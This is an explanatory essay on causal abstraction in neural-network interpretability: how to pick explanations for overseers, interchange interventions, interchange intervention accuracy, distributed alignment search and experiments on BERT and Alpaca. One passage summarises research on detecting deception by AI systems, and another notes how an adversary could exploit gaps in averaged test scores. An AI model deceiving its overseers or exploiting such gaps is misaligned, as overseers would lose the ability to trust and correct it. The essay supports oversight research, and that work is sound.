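# Choosing the level of abstraction for explaining a neural network to an overseer

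## What is being chosen, and for whom?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed coefficients, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum. The numbers each layer produces are called activations. Except in toy cases, a training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

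An overseer is a person, organization, or program that uses an explanation of a network to make a decision about it, such as a company deciding whether to deploy it, a regulator deciding whether to permit deployment, an engineer deciding whether a fault needs repair, or a monitoring program deciding whether to halt a run. An overseer can take in only a small part of what there is to know about the network. The same network has many true descriptions, from a list of every activation to a statement in a few variables, such as "the two inputs are equal", and choosing a level of abstraction means choosing which of these the overseer gets.

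### Why the full list is not an explanation

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can compute every activation on any input, change one, and observe the effect. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in this sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about the network, which is not true of the weather or an economy. A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes this as something of a paradox. A lecturer can walk a class through the arithmetic step by step, and the class will still not know whether the network is safe to deploy or treats all groups fairly.

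Much of the difficulty of explaining a trained network comes from the length of its description. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights that no one they know feels able to grasp. They think understanding requires a compact description, and they doubt that one always exists. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. No short list of rules is known for Go, and after any small number of rules, the remaining ones still matter a good deal. Attempts to compress image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did not get below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed versions were no more readable than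 the originals.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that no short description could replace a Go-playing network and play as well as it does, but overseers seldom need such a description. The two also allow that a lossy model, of eye movements for instance, might predict well enough for some practical purpose. Their argument does imply that a readable description of a network with a complicated job will leave out things that affect its behaviour, so somebody has to choose what to leave out.

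Publishing a network's weights does not remove the need to choose how to describe it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) separates systems that are opaque because their owners keep them secret from systems too complex for any human to follow, and disclosure only helps with secrecy. A program that reads the weights may not do better than a human. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model read the raw parameters of an image network, estimated local statistics with few errors, and inferred details of the training from them. But it relied on prior knowledge of datasets and models to interpret the patterns, so even a correct guess at the training data was weak evidence that it had understood the weights. This is only one study, but it gives some reason to think that an overseer which is itself a program will also need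 a chosen description.

### Explanations, causal models and interventions

Many philosophers of science hold that to explain an event is to give someone the means to answer what-if questions about how the outcome would have differed if the circumstances had been different. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start from this idea and also take the listener into account. For example, Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan, Bob asks why, and she says she was in Rome. The answer works because Bob can infer that she spent time outdoors in the sun. If he knew that it had rained in Rome all week, or already knew where she had been, the same true answer would leave him as puzzled as before.

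The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that the explanatory facts exist in the world independently of the listener, and that communicative habits concern a philosopher of explanation only as atmospheric distortion concerns an astronomer. Whether he is right matters less for oversight than it might seem. Even if he is, an overseer with an hour to spare will hear only some of the explanatory facts, and someone still has to choose which ones.

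A causal model makes the what-if questions precise. It consists of a set of variables, the possible values of each, and a rule for each that computes its value from the values of others. Harding and colleagues model the tan with four yes-or-no variables: whether Alice was in Rome, whether it was sunny there, whether she went to a tanning salon, and whether she is tanned. The rule for the last is that she is tanned if she went to the salon, or if she was in Rome and it was sunny. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and leaves the other rules unchanged. If an intervention sets "in Rome" to no and leaves the weather alone, the tan depends only on whether she went to the salon.

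A neural network is already a causal model, with activations as its variables and weighted sums as its rules. We call it the low-level model. A high-level model is a smaller causal model that someone proposes as a description of the network. Each of its inner variables, called high-level variables, summarises several activations. The theory of causal abstraction defines exactly when such a description is correct.

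### One network at three levels

The hierarchical equality task takes four objects a, b, c and d and asks whether the first pair stands in the same relation as the second. In symbols, the right answer is the truth value of

$$(a=b) = (c=d).$$

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) as examples that are True, and (A, B, C, C) as one that is False. The task comes from psychology, where David Premack introduced a version in 1983 as a test of abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees pass it, but pigeons so far have not. In work on neural networks, an object is usually a short list of numbers. The version in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses four numbers per object, or sixteen for the whole input. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020)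 describes the obvious solution, which is to compute equality three times, once for each pair and once for the two results.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, wrote out by hand a network small enough to follow on paper. It has thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each input represents an object as a single number, 0 or 1. Every unit after the inputs applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

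The first hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(c − d) and ReLU(d − c). At most one of the first two is above zero, so their sum is the distance |a − b|, and the other two give |c − d| in the same way. In the second layer, one unit holds the amount by which |a − b| exceeds |c − d|, another holds the amount by which it falls short, and the last two hold the distances themselves. The output unit adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

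$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\,\big||a-b|-|c-d|\big| - 0.99\,(|a-b|+|c-d|)\,\big).$$

An output of zero counts as True and anything above zero as False. If only one pair differs, the formula gives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is False. If both pairs match or both differ, the output is zero and the answer is True.

One run of this network looks as follows at each of three levels.

| Level | Variables | State on the input 1, 1, 0, 1 |
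|---|---|---|
| Activations | Thirteen numbers | Inputs 1, 1, 0, 1; first layer 0, 0, 0, 1; second layer 0, 1, 0, 1; output 0.01 |
| Two equalities | The inputs, [a=b], [c=d], the answer | [a=b] true, [c=d] false, answer False |
| Input-output rule | The input, the answer | Answer False |

All three descriptions are true, but they support different what-if questions. Suppose someone asks what the network would output if it treated c and d as equal. In the model with two equalities, setting [c=d] to true changes the answer to True. The matching intervention on the network sets the last two units of the first layer to zero, which reduces the output to zero, so the network's answer is True too. As a causal model, the input-output rule has only an input that causes an output, with no variable in between to set, so the question can't be expressed in it. If a hardware fault instead holds the second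 unit of the second layer at zero, the answer on the same input wrongly becomes True, and only the list of activations has a variable for the broken part.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that when a network learns this task through training, rather than having its weights set by a person, inspecting the weights gives no hint of whether it computes the two equalities. Finding out requires special search methods.

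### Two ways of leaving things out

Erik Jenner's essay *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* distinguishes two ways to shrink an explanation of a network, which are to explain part of the network fully or to describe all of it coarsely. He borrows the names from mathematics, where a subset keeps some elements and drops the rest, while a quotient keeps every element but stops distinguishing between some of them. For example, a chapter of a book is a subset of the text, because it gives every word of one part, while a summary is like a quotient, because it outlines the whole plot without giving the exact wording.

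In the small network, a subset explanation might cover just the two units that compare a with b. It would be exact, but the overseer still wouldn't know how the network reaches its answer. The model with [a=b] and [c=d] is a quotient, because it covers the whole route from input to answer but leaves out the sizes of the numbers. Jenner's examples come from larger networks. His example of a subset explanation is researchers' detailed account of how GPT-2 small, an early language model, picks the right name in one narrow kind of sentence. His example of a quotient is the finding that image networks detect edges and curves first and build objects from them later. He thought that most interpretability research at the time produced subset explanations, and he wanted more quotients.

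He also thinks that they work best together, which may be the more useful point for an overseer. A coarse map of a network can show which parts are worth studying in detail. In his example, a module that reasons about human psychology deserves closer study than one that does simple perception. Studying a few units closely can test whether the coarse map is right.

The distinction is not sharp. A reader commenting under the essay points out that a broad, high-level model holds only within some domain, so it too covers a subset, in this case of the inputs. For example, the two equalities describe the small network perfectly when every input is 0 or 1. When the inputs are 0, 1, 0 and 0.004, both pairs differ, so the answer should be True, but the formula gives about 0.002, which counts as False. The same error appears whenever both pairs differ but one difference is more than 199 times the other.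 An explanation in terms of [a=b] and [c=d] should therefore state which inputs it holds for, because an overseer who doesn't know this may deploy the network where the explanation fails.

### Marr's levels

The best-known scheme of levels comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg et al., 2024) explains it with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some notation, say decimal, and adds them digit by digit with carrying. At the implementation level, it uses gears or circuits. The small network's three descriptions roughly match these levels: the input-output rule is computational, the two equalities are algorithmic, and the activations are the implementation. The input-output rule fits only loosely because Marr's computational level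 also includes the purpose of the computation, which the rule alone omits.

He and his colleagues apply the scheme to deception by AI systems. They ask what counts as lying and what about the situation determines whether the system lies, how the system represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and which layers or units carry those representations. They argue that no single level gives the whole picture. Studying every level is sound advice for a research field, but an overseer with limited time cannot follow it. Marr's scheme is more useful to her as a way to sort questions. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) uses it this way, to work out which questions a system's different stakeholders need answered.

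Marr's levels give no reason to prefer one set of variables over another at the same level. The description of the small network in terms of two equalities is algorithmic, but so is a more detailed one that uses the distances |a − b| and |c − d| as its inner variables. This second description is exact for every input, including (0, 1, 0, 0.004), but the reader has to follow a formula with a 0.99 in it.

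### Four questions in one choice

People discussing "the right level" tend to conflate whether a description is true of the network, whether it is simple, whether it helps with a given decision, and who makes that decision. Even in a network with thirteen variables, answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

An explanation can predict a network's outputs correctly and still be false about its inner workings. On inputs of 0 and 1, a model with the variables [a=c] and [b=d] gives the right answer every time, as does the model with [a=b] and [c=d]. But the network's hidden layers cannot be storing [a=c], because every activation after the input layer is zero on both 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0, and a equals c only in the first. An overseer who checked all sixteen inputs would see no difference between the two models. The difference appears when a third kind of object is introduced.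 On 0, 1, 2, 2, the network correctly outputs False, but the model with [a=c] and [b=d] predicts True. This is the practical reason to want what researchers call faithfulness, which is agreement with what the network actually computes.

A simpler explanation can be less accurate. "The answer is always True" is simpler than any explanation above, but it is correct on only eight of the sixteen inputs. The two equalities are simpler than the two distances, but they hold for fewer inputs. How much accuracy to give up for simplicity depends on what the explanation is for.

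*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals. Reporting the distances instead of the equalities changes no decision about deploying the small network if it will only ever receive zeros and ones, but if someone proposes to feed it measurements, the distances reveal a fault that the equalities hide. One can measure such differences by how much better the overseer's decisions turn out with the explanation than without it.

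That number depends on the overseer. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that good explanations fit the goals, interests, limitations and background knowledge of the people who use them. A technician who maintains the hardware needs to know what happens when a unit sticks at zero. An official who must decide whether the network may handle new kinds of object needs to know that it compares a with b and c with d. Both explanations are true of the same thirteen variables, but each would serve the other person poorly.

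## When does a small causal model truly describe a network?

Two small causal models give the right answer on all sixteen inputs of the thirteen-variable network, but only the one with [a=b] and [c=d] describes what happens inside the network. The theory of causal abstraction makes this difference precise by comparing a network with a proposed causal model under interventions as well as on ordinary runs. The model is a true description if every change to the network has the effect predicted by making the matching change to the model.

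### Two routes to the same state

The definition uses two causal models, the low-level model $\mathcal{L}$ (here the network) and the proposed high-level model $\mathcal{H}$, and two functions. The abstraction map τ turns a full state of the network into a full state of $\mathcal{H}$. The second function, ω, maps an intervention on the network to the corresponding intervention on $\mathcal{H}$.

In the small network, τ copies the four inputs unchanged. Under τ, [a=b] is true when the first two units of the first hidden layer are both zero, [c=d] is true when the other two units in that layer are both zero, and the answer is True when the output is zero. τ does not use the second hidden layer. The function ω maps "set the last two units of the first layer to zero" to "set [c=d] to true".

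The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_{i})\big)=\mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)\quad\text{for every allowed intervention } i.$$

Here $\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_{i})$ is the state the network reaches when the computation runs with intervention *i* in place. In words, intervening on the network and then abstracting the resulting state must give the same result as abstracting the intervention and then applying it to the high-level model.

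On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, setting the last two units of the first layer to zero passes this test, because both routes give [a=b] true, [c=d] true, and the answer True. The formula also covers ordinary runs, because supplying an input is an intervention on the input variables.

A summary variable can fit data from an undisturbed system well and still fail this test. Total cholesterol, for example, is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) use a stylised model in which a unit of LDL raises a heart-disease score by 2 and a unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A model fitted to observations, with total cholesterol as the only cause, predicts that one more unit raises the score by 0.5, which is wrong for either kind. Because the effect depends on which kind is added, no rule that uses only the total can be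 right about both actions.

### Which interventions count

The definition depends heavily on which interventions are allowed. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) describe an election in which a campaign uses two advertisements to try to sway 99 voters, divided into three groups of 33. Their high-level model replaces the individual votes with a total for each group. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models, but fixing the vote of voter number 3 has no clear counterpart in a model that contains only group totals, so they exclude it from the allowed interventions.

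Some interventions on high-level variables may also not make sense. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) doubt that, under the ideal gas law, it is meaningful to change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume fixed.

The model with two equalities has no variable for the second-layer unit that a hardware fault might hold at zero, so it truly describes the small network only if the list of allowed interventions excludes such faults. Some definitions don't permit that exclusion. Beckers and colleagues require the list for what they call a constructive abstraction to contain every intervention that τ can translate. Since τ doesn't use the second layer, it translates the fault as no intervention, yet the fault changes the answer, so the model fails. Anyone who gives an overseer a simplified description should therefore also give her the list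 of interventions it covers.

### How the definition developed

Researchers first worked out these ideas for systems much harder to manipulate than neural networks. Chalupka and colleagues (2016) looked for one variable to summarise wind speeds across a grid of places in the equatorial Pacific, and another to summarise sea surface temperatures there. They required that setting the wind variable to a given value have the same effect on the temperature variable, whichever detailed wind pattern produced that value. One value of the temperature variable they found corresponded to El Niño.

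A year later Rubenstein and colleagues gave a general definition, called exact transformation, along with the list of allowed interventions. It states the formula above for models with probabilities. Beckers and Halpern thought it too permissive because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a real difference between two models. So can a convenient choice of ω, which the definition lets the modeller pick separately from τ. They proposed a series of stricter definitions. One drops the dependence on probabilities, a later one derives ω from τ, and the strictest, constructive abstraction, also requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables.

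Geiger and colleagues then adapted the theory to neural networks, where a variable often doesn't have its own separate group of units. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) unifies most of these definitions in one mathematical framework, but reports no consensus on when to use each one.

### Constructive abstraction

A constructive abstraction divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups. Each high-level variable has its own group, which alone determines its value. A leftover group, which may be empty, contains the variables that the description ignores.

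Geiger and colleagues show that three operations are enough to build any such grouping: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. We can get from the small network to the two equalities by dropping the second hidden layer, merging the four first-layer units into two pairs, and then merging each pair's values so that (0, 0) counts as true and everything else counts as false.

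Merging is safe only when the merged items have the same effects. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing three variables with their sum if two settings with the same sum can lead to different outcomes, as happens with cholesterol. In the small network, merging (0, 1) with (1, 0) is safe because the second layer uses only the sum of the two units. Merging (0, 1) with (0, 1000) is safe only if the inputs never differ by that much.

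Lorenz and Tull propose an even stricter condition, under which each individual rule of the high-level model must correspond to an identifiable part of the low-level computation. They leave open how often real cases meet this condition.

### Distributed abstraction

Trained networks often spread a variable over many units, each of which also carries part of something else. In that case, no division of the units into separate groups will isolate the variable, but a change of coordinates might. The invertible function that makes this change is called the alignment map, and a high-level model that passes the test in the new coordinates is called a distributed abstraction.

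Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when both are 1. Its two middle units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2,\qquad y_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2.$$

The output unit undoes the rotation, adds the two results and checks whether the sum is 2. Recovering either $x_1$ or $x_2$ requires both middle units.

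Suppose the model runs on the input (0, 1), which puts 0.34 and 0.94 in the middle units, and we want to know the output if $x_1$ were 1. A run on (1, 0) puts 0.94 and −0.34 there. Copying only the first unit's value from this run into the original run gives 0.94 and 0.94. The output unit then computes a sum of about 1.77, so the output stays at 0, although both inputs are supposed to be 1. To do this correctly, we rotate both states back, which gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), and copy the first coordinate of the second state into the first, which gives (1, 1). Rotating the result forward puts 1.28 and 0.60 in the middle units, and the output is 1.

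This operation doesn't set any one unit to a fixed value, so earlier versions of the theory didn't cover it. A simpler example is changing the tens digit of 372 to 4, which gives 342. Geiger and colleagues identify two properties that make such operations behave like ordinary interventions. The order of two operations doesn't matter when they act on different things, and when they act on the same thing, the later one replaces the effect of the earlier one. Any family of operations with both properties is equivalent to setting variables in some other list, so the variables in that list can count as variables of the network just as the units do.

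The rotation in the example is known in advance, but in a trained network someone has to search for the alignment map. If the search can use any invertible function, it can make almost any high-level model appear to fit.

### The interchange intervention

Testing a proposed abstraction requires choosing values to write into the network, and arbitrary numbers are a poor choice. If c and d differ by 1, writing 0 and 1000 into the first two units of the small network gives an output of about 8, which means False. The high-level model, with both comparisons false, predicts True. This mismatch counts against the two equalities only if the network will ever receive objects that far apart.

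An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's state with values from another run of the same network. The tester runs the network on a source input and records the part of its state that is supposed to hold some high-level variable. The tester then runs the network on a base input, replaces that part of the state with the recorded values, and lets the network compute the rest as usual. The tester makes the same swap in the high-level model and compares its output with the network's.

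Let the base be (1, 1, 2, 3) and the source (1, 2, 5, 5). The small network was written for zeros and ones, but it also handles these inputs correctly. Only the first pair matches in the base, and only the second matches in the source, so the right answer to both is False. Replacing the base's value of [a=b] with the source's makes both comparisons false. They now agree, so the high-level model predicts True.

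| Run | First hidden layer | [a=b] | [c=d] | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 2, 3) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | true | false | 0.01 | False |
| Source (1, 2, 5, 5) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | false | true | 0.01 | False |
| Base, with the first two units from the source | 0, 1, 0, 1 | false | false | 0 | True |

The network's answer does become True after the swap. Neither the base run nor the source run gave that answer, so the swap can't have just left the base's answer unchanged or copied the source's. This makes the result better evidence than a swap with either of those outcomes.

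Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such trials in which the two models agree. For a set *T* of pairs of base *b* and source *s*,

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(b,s)\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{L}(b\leftarrow s)=\mathcal{H}(b\leftarrow s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}(b\leftarrow s)$ and $\mathcal{H}(b\leftarrow s)$ are the answers of the network and the high-level model after the swap, and the bracket counts 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise.

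With zeros and ones as inputs, the small network has 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source. If the first two units of the first layer are taken to hold [a=b], the network and the high-level model agree on all 256, for an IIA of 100%. Suppose the same two units are instead taken to hold [a=c], as part of the rival model that compares a with c and b with d. Take (0, 0, 0, 1) as the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source. Since a equals c in both, the rival model predicts that the swap leaves the answer False, but the network's answer becomes True, so this one swap is enough to tell the two models apart. The rival model agrees with the network on 128 of the 256 pairs.

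An IIA of 50% is no evidence for the causal model here. Exactly half of the 256 swaps leave the network's answer unchanged, so a model in which the two units do nothing would also score 50%. An IIA is informative only when compared with the score of a trivial guess.

IIA also checks less than the full definition, which requires the whole high-level state to match after every allowed intervention. IIA compares only the final answers, and only for the variables and inputs that the tester chose. For instance, a 100% score for swaps of [a=b] doesn't show whether [c=d] is at the location given in the description.

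### When the match is only approximate

Exact abstraction is a demanding standard, and Beckers and colleagues consider an approximate match more realistic in science generally. The ideal gas law, for example, is inaccurate for real gases but still very useful for understanding and controlling them.

Geiger and colleagues turn the yes-or-no definition into a number:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i\sim\mathbb{P}}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_{i})),\ \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big].$$

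Sim measures the distance between the results of the two routes, $\mathbb{P}$ gives each intervention a probability, and $\mathbb{S}$ is a statistic, such as the mean, that reduces the distances to one number. For IIA, Sim records only whether the answers match, every swap in the test set has the same probability, and the statistic is the mean.

The choice of error measure can decide whether a small causal model counts as an accurate description of a network. Geiger and colleagues note that Beckers and colleagues use the largest distance over all interventions, while others, such as Rischel and Weichwald, give the interventions a probability distribution, which allows the error to be averaged. An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how much the two measures can differ. The low-level model adds whole numbers, and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. If τ rounds every number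 down to a multiple of ten, then 17 + 25 = 42 becomes 40, but the high-level model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and zero otherwise. If all pairs are equally likely, the average error is 4.5, while the largest error is 10.

In the small network the gap is much wider. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 100, one nonzero difference is never more than 199 times the other, so the two equalities never fail and the IIA is 100%. If the inputs are drawn at random from the whole numbers from 0 to 1000, the equalities fail in about 0.5% of swaps, so the IIA is about 99.5%. The description fails completely by the worst-case measure on this wider range, because on the input (0, 1, 0, 1000) the network answers False and the two equalities give True.

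Which measure an overseer needs depends on where the inputs come from. If they resemble the test data, an average over that data is a fair guide. If someone who gains from a failure can choose the inputs, an average of 99.5% gives little assurance, because that person only has to find one bad input and can then reuse it.

The worst case is also harder to establish. For thirteen variables, testers can use algebra to find the exact condition for failure, but for a large network they can usually only sample. If the failure rate is about 0.5%, a test of 100 random swaps finds no failures about 62% of the time. A description can therefore score perfectly on a modest sample and still fail on inputs an adversary could find.

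### Does a valid abstraction predict what real actions do?

Jørgensen and colleagues object that even an exact abstraction may give wrong predictions about actions. They argue that interventions are operations inside a mathematical model, whereas actions happen in the world, so a causal model predicts nothing until someone specifies which actions count as which interventions. They call this specification an interpretation. Under a given interpretation, a model is interventionally valid if every action that counts as one of its interventions has the effect the model predicts.

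Jørgensen and colleagues use an invented dialogue to show how a causal claim can become impossible to test. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and tells him to try again. When an attempt leaves A unchanged, she accepts it as confirmation. No experiment could prove her wrong, because she counts an action as the intervention only if the result fits her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable-sounding requirements for interpreting actions as interventions together force this circular interpretation. Two of the four are that an action that behaves exactly like an intervention counts as that intervention, and that no action counts as two interventions with different effects.

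Dropping one of the requirements makes models testable again, and some formally valid abstractions then fail. In one example, the low-level model has a single variable that takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability. The high-level model encodes these values as two binary digits (00 for 1, 01 for 2, 10 for 3 and 11 for 4) and treats the digits as independent coin flips. This satisfies the formal definition of abstraction used by Beckers and Halpern. Setting the low-level variable to 1 makes both digits 0. Because the second digit is then certain to be 0, one natural interpretation treats this action as setting the second digit to 0. Under that interpretation, the high-level model wrongly predicts that the first digit is still a coin flip.

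A high-level model can also make correct predictions without being a formal abstraction. Jørgensen and colleagues construct one that correctly predicts the effects of actions under the same interpretation, although it doesn't meet Beckers and Halpern's definition of an abstraction and the low-level model it came from predicts those effects wrongly.

The objection extends beyond one example. Causal abstraction uses ω to define high-level interventions through low-level ones. But determining which actions count as low-level interventions seems to require a model at a still lower level, and so on without end. Jørgensen and colleagues see no natural place to stop in most sciences. They make an exception for neural networks because a network is built to be a causal model, and it seems clear what it means to set an activation.

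This answers the objection for interchange interventions. A tester who overwrites the first two units of the small network makes exactly the intervention that ω translates. The same is true of an overseer who overwrites activations while the network runs. But the example with binary digits shows that an overseer who plans to change a single variable needs a test that changed only that variable. In that example, the formal definition checked only interventions that fix both digits at once, and the wrong prediction was about fixing one digit alone.

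Overseers mostly intervene on networks in other ways, such as retraining them, and the objection still applies there. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of making a language model more honest. A developer might use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to guide training, or constitutional AI, which trains the model using a written set of principles. People have no shared intuition about whether these count as the same intervention on honesty, or about which of the model's other attributes each may alter. A high-level model with a variable for honesty might pass every interchange test and still not show what either kind of training would do.

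Retraining also changes the weights, and therefore the rules of the low-level model, so an abstraction established beforehand may no longer hold. Suppose further training changed the coefficient 0.99 in the small network to 0.5. On zeros and ones, the network's answers would stay the same, and the two equalities would still have an IIA of 100%. But the equalities would now fail whenever both pairs differ and one difference is more than 3 times the other. Before retraining, they failed only when one difference was more than 199 times the other. On the input (0, 1, 0, 4), the original network correctly answers True, and the retrained one answers False. Repeating the old test would reveal the change only if the test included inputs of this kind.

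## How are proposed variables located inside a network?

A common way to find an alignment map for a trained network is to hypothesize a high-level model and then search the activations for its variables.

Early searches tried groups of units one at a time, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the size of the network, and these searches miss any variable that shares its units with others. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the alignment map by gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments also used to train networks.

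### Distributed alignment search

DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only a rotation of one layer's activations. The steps are:

1. Write down a high-level model and pick the variables to look for.
2. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates each variable gets.
3. Start with a random rotation *R* of the layer's activations. Assign the first few rotated coordinates to the first variable, the next few to the second, and leave the rest unassigned.
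4. Make an interchange intervention in the rotated coordinates: copy one variable's coordinates from a source run into a base run, then rotate back.
5. Make the same swap in the high-level model. Its answer is the target.
6. Adjust *R* slightly so that the network gives the target a higher probability. Repeat from step 4 with new pairs of inputs.

If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the layer's activations on the base and the source, the swap in step 4 produces

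$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P_0\,R\,h_b + P_1\,R\,h_s\big),$$

where $P_1$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero, and $P_0$ does the reverse. Training looks for the rotation that minimises

$$\sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{L}(b\leftarrow s),\ \mathcal{H}(b\leftarrow s)\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the answer that the high-level model predicts. IIA can't guide the adjustments directly because rotating the axes slightly usually changes no answers, whereas the probabilities change smoothly as the axes rotate.

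In the two-input model whose middle units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, the search only has to learn the angle. Suppose the output unit counts any sum above 1.8 as a 2, and we are looking for $x_1$. With no rotation, copying the first middle unit gives the predicted answer on 14 of the 16 pairs of base and source. Rotating back by 20 degrees raises the score to 16. Rotating by 110 degrees copies $x_2$ instead, and the score falls to 10. Any angle between about 10 and 30 degrees also scores 16, so a perfect score doesn't identify a unique map.

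The original test used a trained network with three layers of 16 units on the hierarchical equality task. DAS searched the first layer for the two equalities, with eight coordinates for each, and reached an IIA of 100%. A search through groups of neighbouring units reached 60%, and assigning individual units to match the learned rotation as closely as possible gave 73%. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the same data used to train the rotation. An alternative high-level model, whose only inner variable was the identity of the first object, never got above 55%, close to chance.

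A further check tested whether the variable for the first equality stored the objects themselves. A second rotation, learned inside the first to extract the first object's identity, reached only 51%, so the network seemed to keep the result of the comparison and drop the objects.

The same check gave the opposite result on BERT, an early language model. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a variable for "the first word implies the second", again with an IIA of 100%. But the second rotation split this variable into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. The variable was therefore closer to a record of the two words than to a judgement about them. An overseer told that BERT had already made the judgement at this layer would have been misled, despite the perfect IIA.

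### How many coordinates does a variable need?

In DAS, the researcher chooses the number of coordinates. For a layer with 1,024 units, a thorough search would repeat the whole procedure 1,024 times. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with Boundless DAS, which learns the number along with the rotation.

Each variable *j* occupies the rotated coordinates between two boundaries, $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$, which training can move. Coordinate *k* belongs to the variable with weight

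$$(M_j)_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k-b_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1}-k}{\beta}\right),$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 well inside the boundaries and close to 0 well outside them. A coordinate with weight 0.3 takes 30% of its new value from the source and 70% from the base. Because these partial swaps vary smoothly with the boundaries, gradient descent can adjust them. As training goes on, the researchers lower β, which sharpens the edges, and at the end they round every weight to 0 or 1. If the boundaries close up completely, the search has found nothing at that location.

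### Four hypotheses about Alpaca

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion weights. They prompted it to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four high-level models that all solve the task perfectly.

| Hypothesis | Inner variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
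|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit; whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point of the two limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits, stored as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Each score is the best over three runs, seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, and many positions in the prompt. An IIA can exceed the task accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the network in a better state than it reached on its own. The two boundary models beat a random rotation by at least 0.36 and the other two by at most 0.12, so Wu and colleagues accepted only the boundary models.

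The experiment doesn't settle which of the two models that passed to use. The one with a single variable has a slightly higher IIA, and the researchers suggest this is because aligning two variables at once is harder. But that model is less informative, since it leaves out how Alpaca detects a price that is too high, and someone who picked explanations for an overseer by IIA alone would still choose it.

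The result held when the task changed. A rotation trained on the range 5.49 to 8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51, without retraining. The two-boundary alignment scored 0.83 after the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, and 0.83 when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". As a control, the researchers ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights. It found alignments with an IIA of up to 0.69, but these fell to zero on every transfer test, which makes the transfer scores better evidence than the main scores.

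The two-boundary model also scored 0.71 on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly. Alpaca may therefore use the same variables on those prompts and make its errors elsewhere, which would be useful to know before trying to repair it.

### Comparing search methods on a benchmark

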